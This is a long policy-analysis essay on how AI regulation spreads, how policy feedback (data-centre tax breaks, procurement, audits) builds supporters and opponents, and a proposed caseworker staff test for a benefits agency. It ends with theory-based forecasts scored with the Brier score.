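The European Union is the largest example of a jurisdiction whose rules spread through its market. Companies that need European customers often follow EU rules worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Once companies have paid to comply, they may also want their home governments to impose the same rules on competitors. The effect should be weaker where a company can easily offer Europeans a separate service, as a supplier of benefits software can.

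The EU's rules can also spread in other ways. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) sets out four theories of how countries come to share policies. A country may adopt a policy because experts and international organisations define it as good, because powerful states or lenders make it a condition of their help, because it is competing for investment and exports, or because it has learned from other countries.

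The EU's AI Act has influenced American states less than its supporters hoped. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan observe in *The new frontier* that state bills in 2025 typically dealt with one or two harms rather than taking the Act's comprehensive approach. Colorado's 2024 law, which set duties for "high-risk" systems, was closer to the European model, but the state replaced it in May 2026. Cooley notes that parts of the Act, like the frontier laws, require developers to assess and disclose risks. Pieces of the Act seem easier to copy than its whole structure, as Rogers's point about simplicity would suggest.

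According to the National Law Review, the July 2026 amendment delayed the Act's first high-risk duties to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. Many of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026, so other governments must wait at least sixteen months longer for evidence on how the rules work.

The delay also offers a rough test of why governments follow Europe. If market pressure is the main reason, suppliers would probably slow their preparations both inside and outside Europe. Governments that mainly imitate the EU would probably postpone their own duties soon after, while those that want to learn from results would probably wait until regulators have enforced the rules for a year or two. South Korea would be a good test case because its AI law has applied since January 2026 and has its own category of "high-impact" systems. Colorado is a poor one because it replaced its law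 two months before the European amendment took effect.

Because of the delay, nobody will know for some years whether the Act's duty of competent human oversight preserves caseworkers' skills. The benefits coalition will therefore have to produce its own example.

### A first mover and a smaller test

A large city council that pays housing support would be the best one to act first. Large cities learn better from evidence than small ones, and smaller places imitate them. The council should also have a few experienced caseworkers still on staff, an auditor willing to run the test, and the same supplier as several neighbours. Starting with a council that meets only some of these conditions would be better than waiting for an ideal one.

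The coalition should ask the council for less than a staffing rule. The council's caseworkers would take the annual staff test on 100 closed files of disputed claims, and the council would publish the result without having to meet a minimum. The coalition could also borrow three of Illinois's audit rules: an assessor with no financial interest in the council or supplier, a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and a published summary within 30 days.

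At the earlier rate of 50 claims a month, the test would take one caseworker two months. If 81 of the 100 decisions were sound, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 89%, which is precise enough to distinguish an office that can do the work from one that can't. The test scores 12 out of 15 on Rogers's five features: 3 each for simplicity, observability and trialability, 2 for compatibility because automation stays in place, and 1 for advantage.

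The low score for advantage is a weakness, because a council could publish a terrible result every year and still hire nobody. A later adopter could add a minimum number of trained staff, as Illinois added an audit to a text two other states had already accepted. The coalition should draft the wording in advance and offer it first to councils whose results were poor.

The second adopter should differ from the first. If a small council run by another party gets useful results, other councils will find it harder to dismiss the test as something only a rich city can afford. Two adopters near the same group of councils would also influence each of those councils more than two at opposite ends of the country.

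Local success might delay a national law. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) asked whether city smoking laws increased or reduced pressure for state laws. They found that states with more professional governments were better at learning from their cities. A well-staffed parliamentary committee could likewise use the councils' figures, but a minister could cite the same councils as proof that no national law is needed. The coalition should therefore send the first results to the chair of the public accounts committee, with a direct question about the national agency.

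The coalition should also record every council it approaches, with the date and the answer. If 40 councils hear the proposal and two adopt it within a year, the yearly chance of adoption is about 5%. If the coalition recorded only the two adoptions, it couldn't estimate how fast the test is likely to spread.

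## How early AI policies create supporters and opponents of later ones

A council that adopts the staff test can drop it in the next budget, and whether it does will depend partly on who has come to rely on the test or resent it. Political scientists call this effect of an existing policy on later politics "policy feedback". It already matters for AI because governments are buying AI systems, subsidising data centres and writing rules for schools and developers.

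### Resources, expectations and commitments

In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) explains that policies give people resources and incentives to act, and teach them what to expect from government. Interest groups often form after a policy rather than before it. American Civil War veterans, for example, organised to demand better pensions after Congress began making pensions more generous.

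Some policies also help groups overcome the problem Olson described, in which each member leaves the work to others. Swedish unions ran the funds that paid unemployment benefit, so workers had a personal reason to join a union. AARP, the lobby for older Americans, recruited members by selling them health insurance. It could still recruit this way after the government created Medicare, the public insurance for older people, because Medicare left gaps in coverage.

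Policies can also lead their opponents to organise. In the early 1970s the US Congress passed laws regulating many industries at once. Executives became more aware of their common interests and founded or revived organisations that represented business as a whole. A broad AI law could similarly unite banks, hospitals and employers, while a law covering only benefits software probably would not.

People also make commitments that are hard to undo. The American pension programme, Social Security, pays today's pensions from today's contributions, so a switch to private accounts would make one generation pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. Pierson points out that such lock-in often produces no visible conflict, because people stop discussing alternatives that have become impractical. At the benefits agency, for example, there are no caseworkers left, so nobody proposes a return to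 them.

Pierson expected feedback to matter most where interest groups are not yet well established, because a small early advantage can perpetuate itself. AI policy fits that description well. But Pierson also admitted that the research consisted mostly of persuasive examples, and that nobody knew how common these effects were.

### Social Security and older Americans

Older Americans were once the least politically active age group and later became the most active. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, attributes this change partly to Social Security. It gave older people money and, by letting them retire, free time. It also visibly tied their welfare to government decisions, which gave them a reason to follow politics and gave interest groups a reason to mobilise them.

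The main evidence comes from a comparison of richer and poorer pensioners. Poorer people usually take less part in politics, but poorer pensioners depend more on Social Security. In 1992 the poorest two-fifths of older Americans got over 80% of their income from it, and the richest fifth got 18%. *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell 2002) uses a 1990 survey that asked recipients whether they had contacted an official to complain about their payments. Recipients with higher incomes were less likely to have done so, the reverse of the usual pattern. Voting and donating with Social Security in mind first rose with income and then fell. In a separate 1996 survey, parties contacted poor pensioners about as often as rich ones, but among younger people they contacted the rich more often.

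The key survey included only 235 older people. Campbell's model classified 94.1% of them correctly, roughly the score it would have got by predicting that nobody complained, so probably only about 14 people had. Poorer pensioners may also have had more trouble with their payments, which would have given them more reason to complain. A survey taken at one time cannot show that the programme caused a change over decades. The results fit the theory, but are much weaker evidence than the fame of the case suggests.

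According to Campbell's later review, a programme gains defenders more easily when its benefits are large, visible and long-lasting, and when recipients can find one another. The American family leave law failed to create a constituency because the leave is unpaid and few people can afford to take it.

Fair administration also matters. Recipients of American cash welfare, whose caseworkers could seem arbitrary, came to distrust government and participated in politics even less than their low incomes would predict. People on disability insurance felt that the system followed rules and gave them a voice, and they saw government as responsive. This is a problem for the benefits coalition, because human decisions alone will not turn claimants into defenders, and a consistent AI system might earn more trust than an arbitrary caseworker.

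### Policies that build their own opposition

Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver (2015) studied self-undermining feedback, in which a policy's own effects weaken its support. Organised groups may discover losses they did not expect. Politicians may take up the grievances of voters, who tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. New alternatives may also make the existing policy look worse.

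Medicare shows how much the timing and visibility of costs matter. In the late 1980s Congress capped what patients could pay for catastrophic illness and charged older people for the coverage, with a surtax on the richest 40%. Few patients face such bills, and many already had private insurance against them. Campbell describes how older people successfully lobbied for repeal. The drug benefit that Congress added in 2003 fared better. Most older people could use it at once, general taxation paid for nearly all of it, and it soon had defenders.

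Even well-designed policies often have little effect on the public. *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 578 estimates. More than half of the estimates with usable test statistics were not statistically significant by the usual standard. Across the 94 estimates that Larsen could compare directly, a policy difference of one standard deviation went with an average difference of 0.13 standard deviations in people's attitudes or behaviour. Effects were larger on participation than on general political attitudes. Larsen left out unpublished studies, which are more likely to have found nothing, so the true average may be lower. Lawrence Jacobs and Suzanne Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, likewise argue from the American health law of 2010 that feedback does not always occur.

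The review covers ordinary citizens, not organised groups. Anyone designing an AI policy should therefore pay at least as much attention to the unions, charities, auditors and companies it will strengthen as to the voters it might please.

### Tax breaks for data centres

Tax breaks for data centres offer some of the clearest evidence that early AI policies create both supporters and opponents of later ones. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*, companies in Virginia pay no sales tax on their computer equipment if they invest $150 million and create 50 jobs. The same article puts the exemption's value in 2025 at $1.9 billion, while Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) gives $1.6 billion for the most recent fiscal year.

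When Virginia's Senate proposed to end the exemption, the industry warned that it might stop investing in the state. The exemption had also gained supporters outside the technology companies. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, a union whose members wire data centres, lobbied against the senators' proposal too, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. In June 2026, legislators kept the exemption and taxed data centres' electricity use instead (Bloomberg Government, *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers*, 2026). State senator Danica Roem, who has tried and failed to repeal the exemption three years in a row, told Gurley (2026) that she will try again in 2027.

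Opposition to data center tax breaks has grown in both parties. Moore (2026), in *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks*, counts more than a dozen states that are curtailing or rewriting their exemptions. In Georgia, a Republican senator who had supported the tax break told Bloomberg Government that residents' opposition to a site near his home "probably flipped me 100%". Arizona's Democratic governor wants to abolish her state's exemption, and the Republican governor of Texas has asked for the repeal of his state's, according to NOTUS's *‘The Battle Line Has Been Drawn’ Around Virginia’s Data Centers*.

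Not all of this is feedback from the tax breaks. Opponents say that companies would have built many of the data centres without them. If so, the data centres would have caused anger about noise or electricity bills anyway. Roem's constituents are a clearer example of feedback, because they resent paying a sales tax from which a very rich industry is exempt.

Some of the compromises favour new projects over existing ones, although a theory of lock-in might suggest the opposite. A bill in Washington State would keep the tax break for new data centres but end it for replacement equipment in old ones, which would raise $83 million in the first year (Fortune, 2026). One likely reason is that a company can build its next data centre elsewhere but cannot move one it has finished. Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs and Infrastructure* (2026) presents such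 partial limits as an alternative to full repeal.

### Purchasing, school rules, audits and whistleblowers

Other AI policies are newer, and most of what follows about them is prediction. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. A low first price can lead to a lasting commitment, because once officials have learned to use a product, connected it to their files and trained colleagues, switching costs far more than the licence did. Purchasing can also remove opponents, because caseworkers who retire no longer vote in union ballots or tell committees what the system gets wrong.

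School rules on AI affect people who can organise easily. Parents meet at the school gate, and teachers have unions, some of which fund election campaigns. But a parent's child may leave the school before a rule the parent fought for takes effect, which gives permanent staff an advantage. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced an academy to train teachers to use AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. No school rule caused this, but a union that provides such training may be less inclined to support a ban.

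The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required outside auditors to check the financial controls of companies listed in the United States, suggests who might support or oppose AI audit requirements. Accountancy firms gained regular work, small companies complained about the cost, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest. Illinois's audit rule covers only a few very large AI developers, so opposition from small companies is unlikely, but each of the large ones can afford lobbyists.

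Whistleblower laws gain stronger defenders when they pay whistleblowers. Under the American False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. This supports specialised lawyers who have a reason to protect the Act. California's SB 53 protects AI employees who report dangers but offers them no financial reward.

| Policy | Who gains | Who loses | Who can organise | Observed so far | Predicted |
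|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Suppliers, managers with savings targets | Staff, rival suppliers, future claimants | Suppliers easily, staff until they leave | Very cheap first offers | Suppliers defend renewals as switching gets harder |
| Data-centre tax breaks | Technology companies, construction workers | Other taxpayers, some neighbours | Both sides | Lobbying to keep them, and limits in several states | More partial repeals |
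| Permissive school rules | Software companies, teachers who save time | Pupils who learn less, if any do | Teachers and parents | Companies fund teacher training | Unions bargain over use more than they seek bans |
| Audit duties | Auditors, outside researchers | Large developers | Both | Illinois audits start in 2028 | Auditors lobby for similar laws elsewhere |
| Whistleblower duties | Employees, their lawyers | Developers with something to hide | Lawyers, if cases pay | Legal protection in California and Illinois | Weak defence without rewards or fees |

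### Investors as a constituency

The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment. Their lenders, builders and shareholders all lose if a new law reduces expected profits. Many of the shareholders are ordinary savers. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58% of American families owned shares in 2022, many through funds or retirement accounts. A few technology companies make up a large part of the main American share indexes, so many of these families have money in AI without having chosen to invest in it.

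Public budgets also depend on the industry. Pension funds for teachers and civil servants own the same shares. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that data centres supplied up to 31% of local revenue in places where the industry was well established. A county may therefore need revenue from the industry to fund its schools, even if it worries about losing its own expertise to AI.

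The political effect of these holdings is still a prediction. Suppose a saver has £60,000 in a fund, a quarter of it in AI companies, and a law reduces those companies' value by 2%. The saver loses £300, far more than the £20 a year that a claimant in the earlier example would gain from trained caseworkers. But a fund of that size often moves by £300 in a day, and the saver could hardly tell how much of a fall the law had caused. By Campbell's criteria, the stake is large and long-lasting but not visible or traceable. Savers themselves will probably not lobby for AI companies. Companies and politicians are more likely to oppose regulation by arguing that it would hurt people's pensions, and a market crash would make that argument much stronger.

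The casework measure should escape this opposition. It might cost one supplier part of a £2 million contract, which would not affect anyone's pension.

### If the state needs people less

Policy feedback becomes more worrying when a policy weakens the people who would oppose the next one. When the benefits agency employed hundreds of caseworkers, they could have stopped payments by striking, but the few employees who now manage its contract could not. Gradual disempowerment would take similar power from taxpayers, soldiers and officials, while each year of dependence on AI would make reversal more expensive.

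Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and need less tax from their citizens. Their rulers therefore have less reason to bargain with taxpayers, and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Studies of oil give this comparison mixed support. Michael Ross (2001) examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that greater reliance on oil exports was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian. Many oil states had authoritarian rulers before they found oil. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

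Alaska is a closer match for a rich democracy that relies less on its taxpayers. It abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Residents stayed politically active and defended the dividend. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But their support did not fully protect the dividend. The governor cut it by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision.

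Older Americans also complicate the argument. Only about 10% of them had jobs in Campbell's 1990 survey, so the state hardly needed their work, yet they were among the most politically active citizens. People can evidently stop working and keep their political influence, at least while elections decide who governs. However, younger workers paid for retirees' pensions and expected to claim their own one day. If AI replaced those workers too, the pension programme would lose its income and many of its supporters.

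The danger could be smaller or larger with AI than with oil. An AI company can move its profits abroad more easily than an oil company can move an oil field, so a government may never get enough revenue from AI to ignore other taxpayers. But oil states still need people to staff their police forces and ministries, and AI might eventually replace those people too. The comparison supports the limited conclusion that protections are more likely to last if people win them before the new money arrives. This gives the benefits coalition a reason to act while unions and claimants still have some leverage.

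### A casework measure that gains defenders

A backup team of caseworkers is politically weak for the same reason as the repealed Medicare cover: everyone pays for it, but few people expect to need it. EconoFact (2021) recommends policies that create political support for themselves. For the backup team, that would mean giving some people a benefit they would notice every year.

The law could combine a minimum number of trained staff, yearly drills without AI, a published error rate and a right to a human decision. The costs below use the earlier figures of 50 claims a month for each caseworker and 2,000 disputed claims a month, and assume that a caseworker costs £50,000 a year, including training. Forty caseworkers could attempt every disputed claim. If 81% of their decisions were sound, as before, C would also be 81%, and only better training could raise it.

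| Part of the law | Who would defend it | Who would resist it | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 trained caseworkers | Public-sector union, the caseworkers | Finance ministry | £2 million |
| One week in which they decide the most urgent claims without AI | Auditor, emergency planners, rival suppliers | Managers, present supplier | No extra pay, but about 460 disputed claims wait up to a week longer |
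| Published error rates for staff and system, from 750 files | Researchers, journalists, opposition legislators | Whichever side does worse | About £140,000: £75,000 for outside assessors at £100 a file, and the rest for 15 months of caseworkers' time |
| A right to a human decision on any refusal | Claimants, charities, welfare lawyers | Finance ministry, if disputes increase | Included above, but £2 million more if disputes double |

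The right to a human decision is the part most claimants would notice, so it should start early. But if it started before the agency had trained anyone, people would soon learn that it was worthless. The agency could begin with housing refusals, handled by a few retired caseworkers, then add other claims as recruits finish training. Caseworkers should give written reasons based on the rules, because an arbitrary human decision could discourage claimants from taking any part in politics.

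Most claimants will dispute a decision only once, so charities will have to do most of the work of defending the policy. Parliament could let charities accompany claimants and pay the charities £50 a case. If a quarter of the 24,000 people who dispute a decision each year used the service, it would cost £300,000 a year. The charities would gain income and contact with claimants, somewhat as Swedish unions gained members by running unemployment funds. A body independent of the agency should distribute the money, because otherwise the agency's managers could cut off a charity that criticised them.

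Publishing error rates is the riskiest part for the coalition, because the system may make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. The auditor should publish the rates anyway, along with the number of system errors that caseworkers caught. If caseworkers caught almost none for several years, Parliament would have good reason to keep the team as a backup and stop promising that it makes better decisions than the system.

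Forty jobs are also too few to keep a large union interested for long. Applying the law to every public agency would create more jobs to defend, but it would give every ministry and supplier a reason to unite against it. The coalition should start with agencies that pay benefits and add other services one at a time, beginning with those whose staff and users ask to be included.

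## Testing whether the theories predict anything useful

The plan for the benefits agency depends on theories at every step, from the choice of policy field to the design of a law that creates groups who will defend it. Political scientists built those theories mostly to explain past events. A coalition about to spend several years and most of its money on the plan needs to know how well the theories work as advice and forecasts.

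### Explaining, advising and forecasting

Each use of the theories needs different evidence. An explanation of why American nuclear power lost support has to fit that case better than other explanations do. Advice is good if people who follow it do better than similar people who don't. A forecast has to be more accurate than a simple guess, such as "nothing will change this year".

Some advice is useful without a forecast. Drafting a small and a large version of the staff test takes a few weeks, and the drafts will help whether ministers take an interest in 2027 or 2031. But the advice to approach the audit office before Parliament relies on a prediction of how each will respond.

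Cairney (2023), in *Why Should Health Researchers Use Policy Theories?*, writes that political scientists did not design most of these theories for people who want to influence policy. Public health researchers have still used them to recommend redefining the problem, building alliances, and supporting entrepreneurs who can use a window of opportunity. The benefits coalition is doing all three. Cairney cautions that redefining a problem can take decades, if it happens at all, that alliances may have to work across a huge number of subsystems, and that entrepreneurs' opportunities depend mostly on their surroundings.

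Cairney thinks the theories are better at revealing dilemmas than at solving them. The coalition faces two of the dilemmas he describes. The first is between a national minimum, which would bind every agency, and local trials, which would let staff adapt the test to their own work. The second is that a test designed by experts would produce sound figures but could leave out what claimants know from experience.

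Weible and Cairney (2018), in *Introduction to the 2018 special issue on Practical Lessons from Policy Theories*, complain that scholars often assume, without showing, that their research adds to practice. Taffoni, reviewing their 2021 book on the subject, also describes limited practical relevance as a common problem in the field. In Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, Cairney makes the more modest claim that the theories help people look for influence in the right places. That claim seems about right for the coalition's plan. A direct test of the advice would compare dozens of campaigns that followed it with dozens of similar ones that didn't.

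### What each theory commits itself to

Punctuated equilibrium theory makes firm predictions about the overall pattern of policy change but not about any particular policy. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) expect a burst of change to be under way somewhere almost always, but they accept that nobody can foresee when a given burst will come or how it will end. In the draft chapter *Policy Punctuations*, Jones and Baumgartner call predicting particular events "probably a fool's errand".

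They instead study how many changes of each size occur. Budget changes have fatter tails than small, independent adjustments would produce, so the theory passed a test it could have failed. But the chapter describes three processes that could produce fat tails: cascades of positive feedback, institutional friction, and "decisional sieves", in which decision-makers add constraints until only options far from the present policy remain. Researchers can't tell from the shape of the distribution which process produced it, although the coalition would act differently in each case. If cascades matter most, it should get an auditor, a council and a newspaper to act in the same month. If friction matters most, it should spend its time making the staff test cheaper.

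The advocacy coalition framework is harder to test because, as Weible and Nohrstedt explain, a framework supplies concepts and assumptions, and researchers build testable theories within it. Its users expect core beliefs to be stable and major change rare. One of their hypotheses is that the core of a programme won't change significantly while the coalition that introduced it stays in power, unless a higher level of government imposes the change. If the finance ministry and the agency's managers gave up automation on their own initiative, that would count against the hypothesis.

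Another hypothesis is that major change requires at least one of the framework's four openings, such as an outside event or learning, but that none of them guarantees it. This is almost impossible to refute, because hardly any decade passes without such an opening. Dowding (2018), in a handbook chapter on the framework, argues that most of its hypotheses are fairly trivial and have little evidence behind them. Dowding's test is whether the opposite of a hypothesis would be plausible. For example, the framework's users expect members of a coalition to agree more on core beliefs than on details. The reverse would be very odd, since shared core beliefs make them a coalition. Dowding still considers the detailed histories that the framework inspires vital for understanding policy change.

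A newer critique, *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2026), argues that the framework gives emotion no independent role. This omission may matter most in morally charged disputes, including many arguments about who deserves benefits, where a map of beliefs alone may miss why some legislators join a coalition.

Diffusion models produce the clearest predictions. They estimate the probability that each government will adopt a policy in each year, which anyone can later compare with what happened.

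### Tests on cases the models had not seen

A model can fit past data well by matching chance patterns in it. To check for this, researchers run an out-of-sample test, in which they fit the model to some of the cases and see how well it predicts the rest.

Connor and Clauset ran such a test in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018), using 170 policies that began in American states. Of these, 81 became national through Congress, a court or a presidential order. They described each policy by 40 yes-or-no traits that earlier research had linked to diffusion, such as its subject, its period and whether the first states to adopt it were rich, urban or liberal. They then fitted a model to three-quarters of the policies, predicted the outcomes of the rest, and repeated this with 1,000 random divisions of the data.

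The model, which used forty traits, was right 57.3% of the time on average. Guessing that no policy would become national would have been right 52.3% of the time, a difference of about eight correct answers in 170. A model that used only the five most informative traits did no better than chance. Two statutes may account for much of even the full model's weak signal. Nine of the 14 health policies that began after 1980 became national, five through the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and four through a 1996 law on health insurance.

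Connor and Clauset also tried to predict how many states must adopt a policy before it becomes national. The average was about 25, but the numbers were spread almost evenly between 1 and 50. Guessing 25 every time beat their models. They suggest researchers assume each policy spreads for its own reasons until someone shows otherwise.

The benefits coalition wants to know something closer to whether a particular state will copy its neighbour, which their test doesn't settle. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, examined that question with 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted. For each policy, they fitted the usual model to the early adoptions and refitted it as more states adopted the policy. The estimated influence of neighbours changed a great deal until about 20 states had adopted a policy. It was statistically significant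 in at least one run for only 22 of the 83 policies, and a few of those results are probably flukes because they ran the model many times for each policy.

Berry and Berry used data on 27 state lottery adoptions up to 1986 and found that neighbouring states influenced adoption. That finding held when Mallinson and Jansa extended the data to 44 adoptions by 2013, although the estimated effect shrank. Other findings did not hold up. In 2018 Mallinson and a co-author reported that medical marijuana laws spread between states with similar ideologies, but they no longer found that pattern when they updated the study.

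Only three states have frontier AI laws, so the next few adoptions could change any current explanation of why those laws spread, including the one based on how easy they are to copy.

The causes of diffusion can also change over time. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* reports that adoption by nearby states best predicted a policy's spread from 1950 to 2000, but that political alignment has been the better predictor since then. A model fitted to the spread of lotteries would therefore give too much weight to neighboring states today.

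Some researchers have also tried to make specific forecasts with punctuated equilibrium theory. *Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (2015) used the attention that Congress and the president paid to nuclear energy to predict changes in its research budget, and reports success. This is a proof of concept for one programme whose budget history was already known. Still, it gives the coalition a reason to count parliamentary questions about the agency, in case they increase before the agency's budget does.

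### A simpler rule

A forecaster could ignore all of these theories and simply assume that governments act on a harm when it falls visibly on people whom others can name or locate, and not otherwise. This rule is a cruder version of what Olson and Wilson wrote about concentrated and diffuse interests. It fits several cases. American governments responded to violent crime much sooner than to climate change. Voters rejected data centres, and states passed laws to protect children from chatbots, while an agency that slowly loses its caseworkers gets no attention.

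The rule is wrong about ozone, where governments agreed to cut CFCs mainly to prevent future harm to people nobody could name, and about frontier AI laws, which deal with catastrophes that haven't happened. In both cases only a few companies had to comply, and the largest of them could accept the remedy. The rule is based only on who is harmed, while the theories also cover who would pay for a remedy, who could block it and how easily other governments could copy it. This seems to be where the theories are most useful.

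The rule predicts that nobody will act on the casework finding without a scandal. The theories suggest that councils might adopt the staff test anyway, because it is cheap and threatens nobody's business. If several councils adopt it in a year without a scandal, that will be evidence for the theories over the rule.

The rule has its own weakness, because once a government has acted, it is easy to judge whether a harm was "visible". In a fair comparison, people who don't know the outcomes would rate how visible each harm was.

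### Evidence from one country, and from slower times

Many critics object that the evidence comes mostly from the United States, which has separate branches of government and many points of access. The objection is weakest for punctuated equilibrium theory, because the friction and budget patterns it describes also appear in Europe. Baumgartner and colleagues cite work on Belgium in the 1990s, where parties normally controlled policy but scandals, above all the police failures in the Marc Dutroux child murder case, forced subjects onto the agenda.

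The objection is much stronger for diffusion models. Mallinson and Jansa know of no comparable large dataset on policies adopted by local governments or different countries. The coalition's plan to spread the staff test from council to council in a parliamentary country therefore relies on American evidence.

Another objection is that the coalition framework covers periods of a decade or more, while AI changes in months. A ten-year study of the coalitions that formed after ChatGPT's release could not finish before late 2032. But institutions still make laws, budgets and contracts on their own schedules. Wiener needed a year to turn a vetoed bill into a law, and the European Union has postponed duties that it adopted in 2024. The theories describe these institutions, and AI has not yet sped them up much.

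The problem may change while the institutions deliberate. The agency could replace its system twice before Parliament passes a law about the first one. A remedy that names a technology will become outdated, but a test of what staff can do without any AI should remain useful.

### Do the theories assume that people write the letters?

*The Death of Policy Process Theories?* (Lemor 2026) argues that AI has removed conditions that all the main theories took for granted. Lemor examines punctuated equilibrium theory, the coalition framework, the narrative policy framework and Kingdon's three streams, and finds five unstated premises about political information: that people produce it, that identifiable gatekeepers filter it, that it reflects authentic public opinion, that officials can tell it from noise, and that it refers to events someone can verify. Machines now produce political information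 that looks just like what people produce. Lemor concludes that the theories are dying in the way the historian Thomas Kuhn described scientific paradigms failing, and proposes a new theory with three dimensions that define when the existing theories still hold.

The premises were never entirely true. Long before language models existed, lobbyists wrote letters for citizens to sign and newspapers printed press releases. Punctuated equilibrium theory may also depend on these premises less than Lemor suggests, because it starts from the shortage of attention. A surge in machine-written messages would make attention scarcer, and officials might rely even more on one familiar indicator. Kingdon's politics stream looks more vulnerable, because politicians in it respond to a public mood that they may no longer be able to read.

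Lemor's point matters for the coalition because a councillor who receives 3,000 differently worded letters about the staff test can no longer tell whether 3,000 people care about it or one person generated them all with AI. Councillors used to be able to recognise an organised campaign by its identical wording. Maps of coalitions based on consultation responses become less reliable for the same reason. Evidence that someone can check, such as an auditor's random sample of case files, should become more valuable.

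Baumgartner and two co-authors are more optimistic. According to poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026), their review of fifty years of research describes how automated classification and AI have transformed the study of political agendas. The two views are compatible, because a model might sort a million public comments by topic without revealing how many people wrote them. Lemor's argument would gain support if the number of public comments on a subject stopped predicting whether legislators take it up.

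### What would a forecaster have expected in 2023?

Critics also say that these theories fit any outcome once it is known. One way to test this criticism is to ask what each theory would have led someone in 2023 to expect about AI policy.

| Subject | Reasonable expectation in 2023 | What had happened by December 2026 | Help from the theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party conflict | Coalition framework: loose alliances at first, firmer ones later | More disputes between the parties, but both sponsored 31% of the AI laws enacted in 2026, against 32% in 2025 | Some: right direction, no speed |
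| State action | Punctuated equilibrium: states may act when Congress is stuck. Diffusion models: gradual spread between neighbours or political allies | More than 160 state AI laws, and frontier laws in three states that share no border | Some: allies predicted better than neighbours |
| The 2026 backlash | Punctuated equilibrium: a burst of attention at some point | Voters turned on data centres | Little: neither the date nor the subject |

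The framework's users expect coalitions in a new field to be barely distinct, and Jacobson and colleagues explain the cooperation of 2019 to 2022 this way. They also cite polls that show a growing divide between Democrats and Republicans over AI governance. But someone who knew only that American parties end up disagreeing about most things would also have predicted party conflict over AI.

Democrats controlled the governor's office and the legislature in all three states with frontier laws, which fits the finding that political alignment now matters more than distance. But an early study of state AI laws that Jacobson and colleagues cite found that one-party control did not explain adoption. With so few adoptions, neither result deserves much confidence.

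The simple rule did best on the backlash, since data centres are visible and have neighbours. It did worst on the frontier laws.

Even this modest record probably overstates how well the theories predict, because nobody wrote these expectations down in 2023 and the three subjects are ones that turned out to matter. In 2023 a follower of punctuated equilibrium theory could just as easily have predicted a burst of lawmaking after faked videos in the 2024 presidential election, and that forecast would now be forgotten. If the backlash had never come, the same person could have attributed its absence to friction.

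### Four predictions to the end of 2028

Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing probabilities in advance. The table lists four predictions that resolve on 31 December 2028, each with one probability based on the theories and another based on the simple rule. All the probabilities are judgements, so if a prediction fails, the fault may lie with the theory or with the person who turned it into a number.

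| Prediction | Theory | Probability from theory | Probability from simple rule | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More additional American states require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks than require agencies to keep staff who can work without AI | Diffusion | 0.85 | 0.2 | Staffing laws spread at least as widely |
| A national legislative committee in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia holds a hearing or reports on whether agencies can work without AI, but none of the four countries passes a national law requiring it | Punctuated equilibrium | 0.8 | 0.3 | A law passes before any committee has examined the subject |
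| Leading the Future still campaigns for light national regulation, and Public First for stronger safeguards | Coalition framework | 0.85 | 0.5 | Either network changes sides |
| The first new binding limit on agencies' dependence on AI in those four countries or the EU follows a scandal or outage | Punctuated equilibrium | 0.7 | 0.9 | The sponsors rely only on audits, test results or principles |

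A tie counts against the first prediction, even if both numbers are zero because Congress has overridden state laws. The third prediction lapses if either network closes. For the fourth, a binding limit is a national, state, provincial or EU law that requires agencies to be able to provide an essential service without their AI system. The prediction holds only if the law's sponsors cite an event from the previous 18 months. An earlier scandal isn't enough by itself, because one precedes almost every law. If no such law passes, the prediction lapses. The benefits coalition should hope the fourth prediction fails, since that would mean staff figures can get a law passed without a disaster.

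The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters worsen their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and reports 80% can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 95% to sound confident would worsen the expected score to about 0.18.

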